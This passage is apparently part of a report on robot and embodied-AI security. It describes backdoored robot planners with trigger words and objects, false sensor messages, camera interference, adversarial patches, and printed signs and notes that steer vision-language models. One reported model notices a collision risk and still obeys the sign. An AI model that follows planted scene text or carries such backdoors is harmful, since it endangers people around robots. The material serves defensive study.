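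An attacker with physical access to one device can sometimes use it to send commands to others remotely. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes how an attacker can extract the digital certificate that a vacuum uses to identify itself to the maker's cloud service, then use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. tokay0, the researcher who found the flaw, counted more than 1.5 million Shark vacuums in one region in 24 hours, and around 673,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that he took control of only one other vacuum, which he had bought for the purpose.

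An adversarial patch doesn't spread this way, but with both kinds of attack, identical machines have identical weaknesses. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's entry for the Bluetooth flaw, says that all Unitree models use software derived from the same original code. If a fleet of cars uses one vision model, a pattern that fools one car may well fool the rest.

The Shark case also shows that owners cannot always fix a software flaw themselves. The fault was in the permissions on SharkNinja's servers, so nothing owners installed could have corrected it. The researcher reported it in March 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. dates the fix to 20 July. Until then, owners could protect themselves only by taking the vacuum offline.

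Software flaws are easier to fix, in principle, than a detector's weakness to altered scenes, because a missing check stays fixed once someone has added it. Retraining a detector to withstand one adversarial patch doesn't tell the maker which other patches still work. Even so, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a public database, opened in December 2026, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some of the other 128 may have been fixed without an announcement, but owners can't tell which.

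An outsider could also alter the software updates for all of Unitree's current products, and the robots would trust the altered versions, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). The entry adds that, as of February 2026, there was no publicly documented way of getting such a package into the update process.

An altered scene is harder to investigate than hacked software. If a neighbour misleads a drone's camera with a board and then takes the board indoors, the drone's logs contain ordinary commands from unmodified software. Unless the drone kept its camera frames, investigators may never learn that the board existed.

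### Cases near the line

One way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is by where the false information first existed. If it reached the sensor as light, sound or radio waves, someone manipulated the environment, whereas if it first appeared in the machine's messages, code or model, someone compromised the software. Most attacks are easy to classify this way, but some are harder.

**False satellite signals.** A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of radio signals. An attacker who transmits imitation signals can shift the result, and Feng and colleagues warn that the error may lead to unsafe navigation or a collision. This is environmental manipulation, because the false signal enters through the antenna and leaves the code unchanged. Unlike a stop sign, a satellite can add a digital signature to its messages, as those in Europe's Galileo system do.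 The signature stops an attacker from inventing a message, but not necessarily from recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it late. A delay of a ten-millionth of a second makes a satellite seem 30 metres farther away.

Suppose a parcel label carries a QR code that exploits a programming error in a robot's decoder and lets the attacker run commands. The attack would enter through the scene but compromise the software, so describing the entry and the effect separately works better than choosing one category. The Wuhan survey lists QR codes under the physical semantic environment, where the usual problem is that a machine gives scene content too much authority. Here, the attacker would gain control even if the robot were built to ignore instructions on labels, because the damage happens while the decoder is still reading the code. The fix is an ordinary correction to the decoder.

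RoboSpoof's altered images replace a doll with an apple that the camera never captured, so an attacker who made the same change would be compromising software. If the attacker was on the link between the camera and the model, encrypting and signing the camera's data would be a sensible defence.

Under the survey's own procedure, however, the edited feed counts as a perception attack, alongside patches. For difficult cases, Liu and colleagues provide twelve questions to ask in order, and the first "yes" determines the classification. The question about altering an image or another sensor signal comes before the one about networks and credentials. Grouping them together seems unhelpful to a defender, because training a model to withstand patches would do little against someone who can replace the whole picture.

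A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built one for household robots that get their plans from a language model on a central server. A robot's maker can adapt that model to the robot's tasks by training a small set of extra parameters instead of retraining the whole model. In this threat model, the attacker either trains those parameters or supplies the data for them, but has no access to the central model or the robot's hardware. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

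The team tested seven openly available models, including GPT2-Large, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. None was a leading model in 2026. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the planners wrote out every step of the malicious plan in 97.3% to 100% of trials. Without the word, they behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time. On ordinary household tasks in a simulator, run with five of the models, the backdoored versions had slightly higher average success rates than the clean ones. A manufacturer that checked only whether the robot did its job would therefore have missed the backdoor.

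The trigger has to be fairly specific, or people will notice the backdoor. When the researchers planted ten triggers picked by older methods, unrelated words set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method reduced this to 2.5%. All these percentages describe written plans. The physical evidence is a laboratory demonstration in which a robot arm was ordered to serve an apple, with the trigger word added to the order, and "cut" a toy hand with a toy knife.

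MuTRAP's triggers are words in the user's instruction, so an attacker needs a way to get one into the command. Other backdoors respond to things the camera sees. *BadVLA* (2025) planted one in OpenVLA, the robot model that AerialVLA also builds on, with a red mug as one of its triggers. In simulation, the reported attack success rate with the mug was 100% on one set of tasks and above 93% on the others. Without the mug, the model still completed 96.7% of the tasks in one set. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) needs both a physical object and a particular phrase, and it makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements the attacker chose beforehand. The paper tested it on physical robots as well as in simulation. *FlowHijack* (2026) makes the trigger harder to spot by using the state of an ordinary object or something in the background.

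The backdoor triggered by the mug is a software compromise rather than an environmental attack, because the attack entered during training. The mug is real, the camera records it correctly, and the person who put it on the table may have meant no harm. Liu and colleagues also assign backdoors to the supply chain, regardless of what triggers them. Searching the kitchen for suspicious objects would be a poor defence. The maker needs to know who trained the model and on what data, and to replace the model if the answers are unsatisfactory.

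A robot's distance readings can be false because someone aimed a laser at the sensor or because a program inside the robot sent false numbers. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested the second case. The software for a simulated wheeled robot converted laser range readings into a short text describing how close things were in eight directions. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the text and chose whether to drive forward, turn left or stop. A rogue program sent false readings over the robot's internal messaging system.

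Dorzhiev ran three versions of the attack 30 times each, and all 90 runs succeeded. The model turned to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there, and it stopped when the readings placed obstacles on every side. It also stopped when the readings showed obstacles everywhere except straight ahead, although it could have driven forward.

Dorzhiev says the 100% success rate was to be expected, because the controller didn't compare the readings with another sensor or with earlier readings. An attacker with this much access could also have sent commands straight to the wheels, but false readings are harder to detect. The commands still come from the robot's usual controller, and the logs look like those of a robot that stopped because something was in the way. The experiment had no live simulated sensor for the false readings to override, so it doesn't show that a person with a laser could do the same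 from across the room.

This was a software compromise because the false readings first existed as messages, and Dorzhiev says authenticated messaging would prevent it. Liu and colleagues classify it by whether the attacker first corrupted the raw reading or the description the software built from it, but neither category would lead a defender to the missing authentication.

*RIPA* also tested false text instructions, like those a robot might read from a label, on five language models, running each of three variants 100 times. A model's size didn't predict its resistance. Llama-3.3-70B followed the false instruction every time, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ignored one variant every time and obeyed the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared completely vulnerable to one variant after five runs but followed it in only 61 of 100 runs, which is a reason to distrust studies with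 few trials.

Dorzhiev then added a filter that checked incoming text before the model read it. It stopped all the attacks that used known patterns, but 58 of 570 attempts with disguised wording succeeded. The filter did not stop the false range data, because it checked only the messages that contained instructions, and the description of the robot's surroundings reached the model by another route.

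## Attacks on what the camera records

Dorzhiev's false range readings came from a rogue program inside the robot. An attacker who can't install such a program can still attack from outside, either by interfering with the camera so that it records a corrupted image or by showing it a pattern that it records accurately but the model misreads.

### Interfering with the camera

A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells. During the exposure, each cell collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and the electronics turn the charge into a number, usually between 0 and 255. A processor then corrects the colours, the brightness and sometimes the blur. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages.

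Glare is the simplest of these attacks. A full cell can't register any more light, so it reads 255 whether there is a hand or a table behind the glare. A laser aimed at the lens can fill many cells at once. A weaker light may still cause trouble, because many cameras set their exposure automatically. If one corner of the picture is very bright, the camera may shorten the exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture.

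A projector can put a false picture on a wall or send it straight into the lens:

recorded light = light from the scene + light from the attacker

An attacker who projects a false picture onto a wall can only add light. If a dim wall sends 10 units of light towards the camera and the projector adds 20, the lit part is three times as bright as the rest. In sunlight, the same wall might send 1,000 units, and the projector would brighten it by only 2%. Projected pictures are therefore mainly a danger indoors or at night.

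Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the rows of cells one after another. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows and a ceiling lamp flickers 100 times a second, the lamp brightens and dims twice during the readout. With a short exposure, the picture then has two bright bands and two dark ones, even though the lamp lit the whole room evenly at every moment. A flickering laser can put coloured stripes across an image in the same way.

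The cable between the sensor and the processor can pick up electromagnetic interference, like an aerial. Each cell in the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, in a pattern that alternates from row to row, and the processor estimates the cell's two missing colours from neighbouring cells. If interference garbles one row and the processor drops it, the rows below no longer match the expected pattern and come out in the wrong colours. A worse error can join part of one frame to part of another.

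Sound can blur an image if the camera has a stabiliser. The stabiliser relies on a motion sensor with a tiny moving part inside, and ultrasound at the right pitch makes that part vibrate. The camera then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs an image that would otherwise have been sharp.

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested all these effects on four VLAs (OpenVLA, a later version called OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast). Earlier work such as *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) had imitated bad viewing conditions by digitally blurring images or changing their brightness. Lu and colleagues instead recorded how a laser and a projector affected a real camera, and modelled the other effects on earlier publications. They overlaid the results on the robot's view in LIBERO, a widely used simulator of tabletop tasks. Then they aimed real signals at a real robot arm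 with one camera facing the table and another on its gripper. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the VLA and can only aim signals at the sensors.

The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed. The simulated figures are averages over four groups of tasks at the strongest setting. The real task was to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere.

| Interference | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | π0, simulated | π0, real arm |
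|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 of 10 | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser glare | 48% | 0 of 10 | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 93% | 1 of 10 | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 83% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 96% | 0 of 10 | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic frame errors | 66% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 45% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 1 of 10 |

The original OpenVLA fared worse, completing no simulated tasks under the strongest glare or blur and no tasks on the real arm under any of the six camera attacks. The attacks made the arm drop objects, collide with things, pick up the wrong item or move erratically.

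Lu and colleagues say the real results align strongly with the simulated ones. Interference did cause failures in both, but for the two models in the table it caused far more in the real trials. Colour stripes hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, yet it failed all ten real trials with them. Memorisation may explain the gap. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which movements go with which scenes and instructions, which would let a robot finish a familiar simulated task with a damaged view. A real table is probably less predictable. The sample is also small. A robot that would succeed a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten trials in a row.

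*Phantom Menace* doesn't give the distance between the equipment and the cameras, which matters for assessing the threat. Sound from a small loudspeaker drops to about a quarter of its intensity each time the distance doubles. A laser beam spreads much less, but the attacker has to keep it on a small lens that may be moving. The paper is therefore good evidence of what a corrupted image does to a robot, but weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could corrupt the image from across the street.

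An ordinary lamp can disrupt a robot, according to *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026). The paper describes spotlight attacks on SmolVLA, a small VLA, with 500 simulated runs in each of three groups of tasks. Training the model on images with varied lighting seemed to solve the problem, but experiments with a real robot showed that the model had learned to ignore colour. It would therefore be unable to follow a request to fetch the red mug and leave the blue one.

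### Computing a pattern that works from many angles

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or object surface that someone has computed to make a vision model err. Suppose an attacker wants a drone's detector to miss a parked car. The attacker looks for the pattern δ* that solves this problem:

δ* = argmax over δ of E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ), y ) ]

δ is a candidate pattern, written as a list of colours, one for each small square of the print. The scene x is a picture of a driveway with the car on it. The viewing condition t is a combination of angle, distance and lighting, such as 40 degrees from head-on, 6 metres away, under cloud. A(x, δ, t) is the image the camera would record with the pattern on the car under that condition. The detector f turns this image into an answer, and y is the correct answer, "car". The loss L is a number that grows as the detector's answer gets further from the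 correct one. E means the average over many scenes and viewing conditions, and argmax means the pattern that makes this average largest.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can look for the pattern that brings the output closest to that answer. Attackers usually limit the pattern's size. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for instance, sets a maximum visible area and averages over random placements, so that a single patch has to work across scenes and moments.

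If the attacker has a copy of the detector, which security researchers call white-box access, software can calculate how the loss would change if one square of the pattern became slightly redder or darker. The software makes thousands of these small changes at once, recalculates and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the target model and often computes the pattern on a substitute model, hoping it will also fool the target.

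Averaging over views lets a pattern work outside the computer. For example, an attacker might compare two patterns from ten camera positions. The first causes a loss of 10 from one position and 0 from the other nine, so its average is 1. The second causes a loss of 4 from every position, so its average is 4. An attacker who optimised for the average would choose the second pattern. One who optimised for the single best view would choose the first, which would stop working as soon as the drone moved.

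Distance has a similar effect. If a stripe 1 centimetre wide covers four pixels at 1 metre, it covers only one at 4 metres. Beyond that it blends into its neighbours, and a pattern that relies on such stripes has no effect. Averaging an attack's success over several distances favours patterns that also contain larger shapes. The pattern may still fail under conditions the attacker left out, and even with a high average it may do nothing from some views.

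In the best-known early demonstration, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier then labelled it a speed limit sign in most of the test images, including frames filmed from a moving car. The team had computed the stickers' positions and colours using varied views of the sign. The classifier was a small research model that received pictures cropped to the sign. It controlled no vehicle, so the experiment measured only wrong labels, not their effect on driving.

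### Patches against robot arms

A robot's view changes as it moves, so attacking it is harder than attacking a model that labels a fixed photograph. The movement also lets researchers measure whether the robot fails at its task instead of counting wrong labels.

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of attacks called VLA-Fool, tested entirely in LIBERO against a version of OpenVLA adapted to LIBERO's tasks. The patch attacks required white-box access. The software inserted each patch into a fixed part of the robot's camera image, so no patch had to work when printed. With a patch that imitated a small object in the scene, the robot failed 64% to 95% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. With a patch on the robot's arm, it failed every time. A patch on the arm stays in view as the arm moves, but a real attacker would have to get close enough to stick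 it there.

VLA-Fool also added various kinds of random noise to the images, which requires no knowledge of the model. Average failure rates ranged from 48% to 85%. These figures are hard to interpret because the results don't include a failure rate for clean images. In *Phantom Menace*, an OpenVLA model adapted to the same simulator failed about 24% of tasks with its cameras working normally, and 46% of the longest ones. If the model in VLA-Fool was similar, a good part of the failures under noise would have happened anyway.

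*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison. The researchers used white-box access to FastWAM, a world action model, which chooses movements using predictions of how a scene will change, to compute a square patch 25 centimetres on each side. They tested the same patch on FastWAM and four other models in LIBERO, with 400 runs per model in each condition. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the patch lay under one of the objects the robot had to handle. The figures are for the more effective, on average, of two versions of the patch. "Elsewhere" means whichever of three other spots on the tabletop reduced task completion the most.

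| Model | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Computed pattern under the object | Computed pattern elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96 | 62 | 33 | 73 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 92 | 37 | 81 |
| Cosmos Policy | 99 | 86 | 39 | 75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 88 | 50 | 78 |
| π0 | 93 | 76 | 26 | 51 |

For FastWAM, the random pattern cut the success rate by 33 percentage points, and replacing it with the computed pattern cut another 30. More than half of the harm came from the presence of a large, colourful square under the object. A random square under the object even did more harm than a computed one elsewhere on the table. For LaWAM, the random pattern made little difference, so nearly all the harm came from the adversarial design. Without the random pattern for comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to that design in both cases.

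The dependence on position requires an attacker to know where the robot's task will take place, but it also means that moving the paper patch could let the attacker choose which object the robot mishandles. In six tasks with two movable objects, the researchers moved the patch from under the first object to under the second without recomputing it. Across the five models, the robots completed only 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot still handled the first object properly, and recordings suggested that the problems mostly began at the second.

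These runs were in simulation. Liu, Lin and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the setup and results are in a supplement, and the paper itself gives no success rate for that test.

### What happens when the camera moves

A flat pattern looks smaller from the side. Its apparent area is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle measured from head-on, falling to half at 60 degrees and about a sixth at 80 degrees. A camera on a robot's wrist passes through many viewing angles in a few seconds.

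*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat patch with a solid object, a mustard bottle covered in a computed pattern. The target was a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. It was much smaller than a VLA and took no instructions in words, and its only task was to move a gripper to a can of tomato soup. The researchers had white-box access and computed both patterns in the same simulated environment for a fair comparison. They ran 500 simulated trials per setting, all from positions where the robot could reach the can when nothing interfered.

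| Viewing angle | Flat patch drew the gripper to itself | Solid object drew the gripper to itself | Robot missed the can, flat patch | Robot missed the can, solid object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| 30–40° | 46% | 64% | 65% | 74% |
| 60–70° | 15% | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 70–90° | 11% | 34% | 44% | 57% |

Viewed head-on, the two were about equally effective. Viewed from the side, the flat patch almost stopped attracting the gripper, although the robot still missed the can in 44% of trials. It is easier for an attacker to make the robot fail than to make it go to a particular place.

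A further experiment tested a pattern designed only to make the robot's movements wrong. It caused failure in 15% of trials, compared with 82% for the pattern that drew the gripper towards itself. Lee and colleagues explain that the less effective pattern disrupted the robot only intermittently because it did not steer the robot towards the object. Once the object had left the picture, feedback in the control loop allowed the robot to recover. The more effective pattern worked by keeping itself in front of the camera.

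The team then printed patterns for a cube and a cylinder and tried them on a real robot with a camera on its wrist, running 30 trials per shape in each of two settings. The gripper came within 10 centimetres of the attack object in 71 of the 120 trials, and the robot missed its proper target in 82. These rates were lower than in simulation, where the robot missed its target more than 80% of the time with both shapes. The share of trials in which the object attracted the gripper fell to between 40% and 47% when someone moved the object during the task, 37% to 43% when other things partly hid it, and 33% to 37% under constantly changing light.

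The published tables don't include how often the real robot missed its target when a plain cube or cylinder was put where the attack object had been. How often the gripper went to the attack object is more convincing evidence than how often the robot failed, because a robot whose control was merely disrupted could end up anywhere.

### How much of the model the attacker needs

VLA-Fool and *Beyond the Patch* used a complete copy of the target model to create their patches. So did *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), by Wang, Han and colleagues, which presented one of the first patch attacks on OpenVLA. Attackers can easily meet that requirement for some robots. OpenVLA and π0 are openly available, so if a company builds its product on either one, attackers can use the public model as a good substitute, even if the company keeps its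 modified version secret.

Lee and colleagues' pattern attracted the gripper in 57% to 71% of trials on three simulated policies with different internal designs, compared with 79% on the network they had used to compute it. Liu, Lin and colleagues went further and used no information from inside the four other models. But all five models had learned the same LIBERO tasks, and the attackers computed the patch knowing the positions of the cameras and objects, which a stranger in a warehouse would have to guess.

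*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that requires no prior knowledge of the model's design or the robot arm. The patch acts on the model's internal summaries of the image and the instruction. According to Yan and colleagues, the attacker still needs the part of the model that produces those summaries. One version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) requires only that the attacker can submit images and instructions and see which movements the model predicts. The resulting patch looks natural and is meant to produce a movement the attacker has chosen. A company could make this version harder to carry out by limiting who can query its model.

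An attacker may not know in advance what the robot will do. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker sees only the first part of a run and computes one fixed patch for the rest. They report large drops in task success in simulation and on real robots.

Differences between models provide some protection. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) notes that some attacks rely on how OpenVLA produces movements and can't be applied directly to π0. Attacks on how a model processes images seem to transfer better, presumably because models with different outputs can still process images in similar ways.

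### Removing one object from the picture

Vision-language model (VLM) planners have an accidental defence against crude image attacks. If an attack scrambles everything the model sees, the model's description of the scene no longer fits its task. It may then reply that the objects it needs aren't there, and the robot does nothing. In *AdvEDM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by changing only one object in the scene.

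Suppose a car's camera sees a road, two parked vans and a pedestrian. The attack makes tiny changes across the image that remove the pedestrian from the model's internal summary but leave the road and the vans. The planner then receives a plausible street scene, and the car drives on. A second version adds an object that isn't there.

The attacker in *AdvEDM* needs only the part of the VLM that encodes images and text. Developers often take this part unchanged from a public model, even when they train the rest on private data. *AdvEDM* tested four VLMs on 100 road scenes from each of two collections. Removing an object produced the intended wrong decision in 75% of cases on one collection and 81% on the other, and adding one did so in 72% and 76%. Three older attacks succeeded in between 14% and 20% of cases on average. On 100 photographs of objects on a desk, removal succeeded in 69% of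 cases and addition in 65%. The models included LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Otter, none of which was a leading model in 2026.

These success rates cover written decisions, not completed movements, though the team also connected the models to a robot arm and showed that the decisions changed its movements. The attack is digital, so it is a software compromise, like the edited video in RoboSpoof. Because it makes small changes instead of replacing the whole picture, a person who looked at the footage afterwards would probably see nothing wrong.

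### The objection that patches are too fragile

Jiajun Lu and colleagues made this objection in 2017, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They photographed altered pictures from a range of distances and angles, and found that neural networks still recognised most of them correctly. They argued that a car driving towards an altered stop sign would misread it only over a short stretch of road. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

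In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over views, as in the formula above, to produce a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. By then, Jiajun Lu and colleagues had found that standard object detectors, which have to find a sign in a whole scene instead of receiving a cropped picture of it, still recognised the stop sign with stickers. That was a fair criticism of the sticker experiment, but in *ShapeShifter*, Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues later fooled one of those detectors with their own printed stop signs.

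Changes of view do not always defeat a physical pattern. Lee and colleagues' cube and cylinder worked on a real robot while its camera moved, and often when the object was moving or partly hidden. The objection is still partly right about ordinary flat patches, which are much less effective when seen from the side. A patch in the wrong place on the table may also do less harm than a random one in the right place.

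Fragility also matters more to some attackers than to others. Someone who wants to stop one car at a specific moment needs a pattern that works nearly every time, but someone who wants to disrupt traffic can use a pattern that usually fails. If a pattern on a wall fooled 5% of passing cars, and 100 vulnerable cars passed each day, it would cause about five errors a day. A robot arm with a fixed camera may be an even easier target, because it always sees the same bench from the same angle and the attacker needs a pattern for only that view.

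The physical evidence is still limited. Most of the large numbers come from simulators, while the real-world experiments ran tens of trials per condition, in laboratories where the same people set up both the robot and the attack. In their survey of embodied AI security, Liu and colleagues ask future studies to report whether an attack works in the physical world, carries over to other robots and persists through a long task. *Beyond the Patch* tests physical attacks well, but it used one kind of real robot and a task that consisted of a single reach. None of these robot studies tested a production car, which may combine many frames and several sensors before it brakes or steers.

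## Written text that a robot treats as an instruction

Many of the models that control robots can read, so an attacker can use words instead of computing a pattern or interfering with a camera. Physical prompt injection means placing readable text in a scene so that a model treats it as an instruction or as decisive evidence. In the example of the neighbour whose board lures a delivery drone onto his lawn, the drone's camera takes a sharp picture and its vision-language model (VLM) reads every word correctly. The mistake is letting a board on a lawn change the delivery address, so a sharper camera would only make the attack more reliable.

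Text can relabel an object, as when someone sticks a drink label on a bottle of bleach. It can also make a claim, such as that a roof is clear of people, or give a command, such as an order to land. A designer can try to stop a robot from obeying commands in the scene, since a delivery drone, for example, doesn't need to take orders from signs. Labels and claims are harder to rule out because a kitchen robot needs labels to tell salt from sugar, and a driverless car should respond to a notice that the bridge ahead is closed.

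### Signs aimed at drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested text of all these kinds in *CHAI* (2025), which they presented at SaTML 2026, a conference on machine learning security. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle, hack its software or see inside its model, but can put text where the camera will see it, for example on a roof the attacker owns or on a temporary display. The attacker can also send test pictures to the same model and read its answers. They also assume that the attacker knows the task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Although they argue that product documents often disclose such prompts, many attackers would still not have them.

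A sign's colours matter as well as its wording. In one driving scene, the same text failed in one set of colours and succeeded in another. The researchers therefore chose content and appearance together. A second language model proposed short phrases, and software then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that misled the target model in the most pictures of the scene. Because each sign was designed to work in many pictures, the attacker didn't need to know exactly where the camera would be. For the landing task, signs designed for a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures worked on 71% of the new ones.

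The attack's success depended more on wording than on colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, it succeeded 6% of the time with optimised colours and poorly chosen words, 26% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 73% when both were optimised.

The next table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, on pictures the researchers had not used to design the signs. They added the signs to these pictures digitally. The landing sign was worded as a statement of fact, the driving signs were worded as commands, and the sign in the search task gave a car a different label.

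| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone chooses a crowded roof over an empty one | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| A car takes the wrong action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| A search drone takes an ordinary car for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

With no sign present, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving cases, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The highest success rate is 95.5% in the paper's introduction but 92.5% in its tables.

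The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it went there in 92% of runs, even though its height, its angle and the lighting varied. The paper doesn't give the number of runs.

In a physical test, the team placed a second small robotic vehicle in front of the first, so the right command was to stop. In some trials, they put a printed sign either on the second vehicle or beside it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of trials without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These rates appear to count the models' commands in response to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not actual collisions.

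In one answer, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then chose to proceed, explaining that the sign suggested this was safe. If that explanation is accurate, the model had the evidence it needed to stop but gave more weight to the sign.

Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the driving decision in the team's examples. Many passers-by might not understand a sign in another language, so they might be less likely to notice that it is suspicious and report it.

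Burbano and colleagues also tested an adversarial patch on the landing task against LLaVA, a VLM. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40%. Words therefore look like a more practical way to mislead a model that can read, although the sign tests used different models.

### Notes on a sorting table

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) found much lower success rates. The team, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, photographed a table with three coloured baskets and a printed note. They gave each photograph to a VLM and asked it to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. The right answer was always the blue basket. Twenty of the notes were misleading, and one, a friendly greeting, served as a control. The researchers combined these 21 notes with three table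 layouts, three versions of the operator's command and three models, and ran each combination 10 times, for 5,670 trials. No robot arm carried out the plans.

The misleading notes produced the outcome the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while the greeting never produced it. The following table shows that results depended heavily on the kind of note. Each range in the table covers the three versions of the command.

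| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label for a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claim to come from the operator, the system or a safety authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

Notes that claimed authority worked best on GPT-4o and Gemini, although anyone can print such a note. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command included a rule for sorting fruit and vegetables. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. With that command, the notes' overall success rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini, compared with 19% and 21% for a command that only said to put a fruit in the blue basket. An operator who explains the task more fully to make the robot safer could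 therefore make it easier to mislead.

The models also had to explain their plans, and a keyword search found that the explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. The researchers call this conscious compliance, but a keyword search can't establish that. The result does suggest that a monitoring program could catch many of these attacks by reading the explanations, if it could distinguish them from cases where a model mentioned the note and rejected it.

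Qwen's low rate may not mean that it is better at rejecting false instructions. Its explanations usually didn't mention the note, and Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a more conspicuous note might work. They also say that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned the note, but by their own count it mentioned the note and rejected it in 20.2% of the failed attacks.

### Why the success rates differ

GPT-4o took part in both studies, so the choice of model doesn't explain why one found rates around 90% and the other 27%. Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that worked on the model they were attacking. Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes in advance and averaged the results, including those of notes that never worked. With the simplest command, the four kinds of note gave GPT-4o this average:

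(0% + 0% + 56.7% + 20.0%) ÷ 4 = 19.2%

A real attacker would use the best note available. The most successful note in the Singapore study, which claimed an operator's authority, worked in 80% of trials on average across the three models.

The tasks differed too. In the landing test, the drone's model had to decide which roof was safe, and it could read an answer on the sign. On the sorting table, the operator had already named the right basket, so the attack worked only if the model followed the note over a clear command. The Singapore figure therefore applies to simple notes that nobody had tuned, while the figures from *CHAI* apply to attacks prepared for a particular model and task. Neither is an estimate of how often people attack robots this way.

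All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. In Dorzhiev's tests, which used no camera, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed one false text instruction in most runs, so at least one recent model still has the weakness. RoboHarm tested two leading 2026 models, but with dangerous requests from the user rather than misleading signs.

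### A false label that stays in the robot's memory

Plain labels can work on a robot that uses them to identify objects, though they never worked on the sorting table. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested this on a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. The robot recognised objects with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web and responds to words in a picture as well as to shapes, so a sticker with an object's name can score about as high as the object itself.

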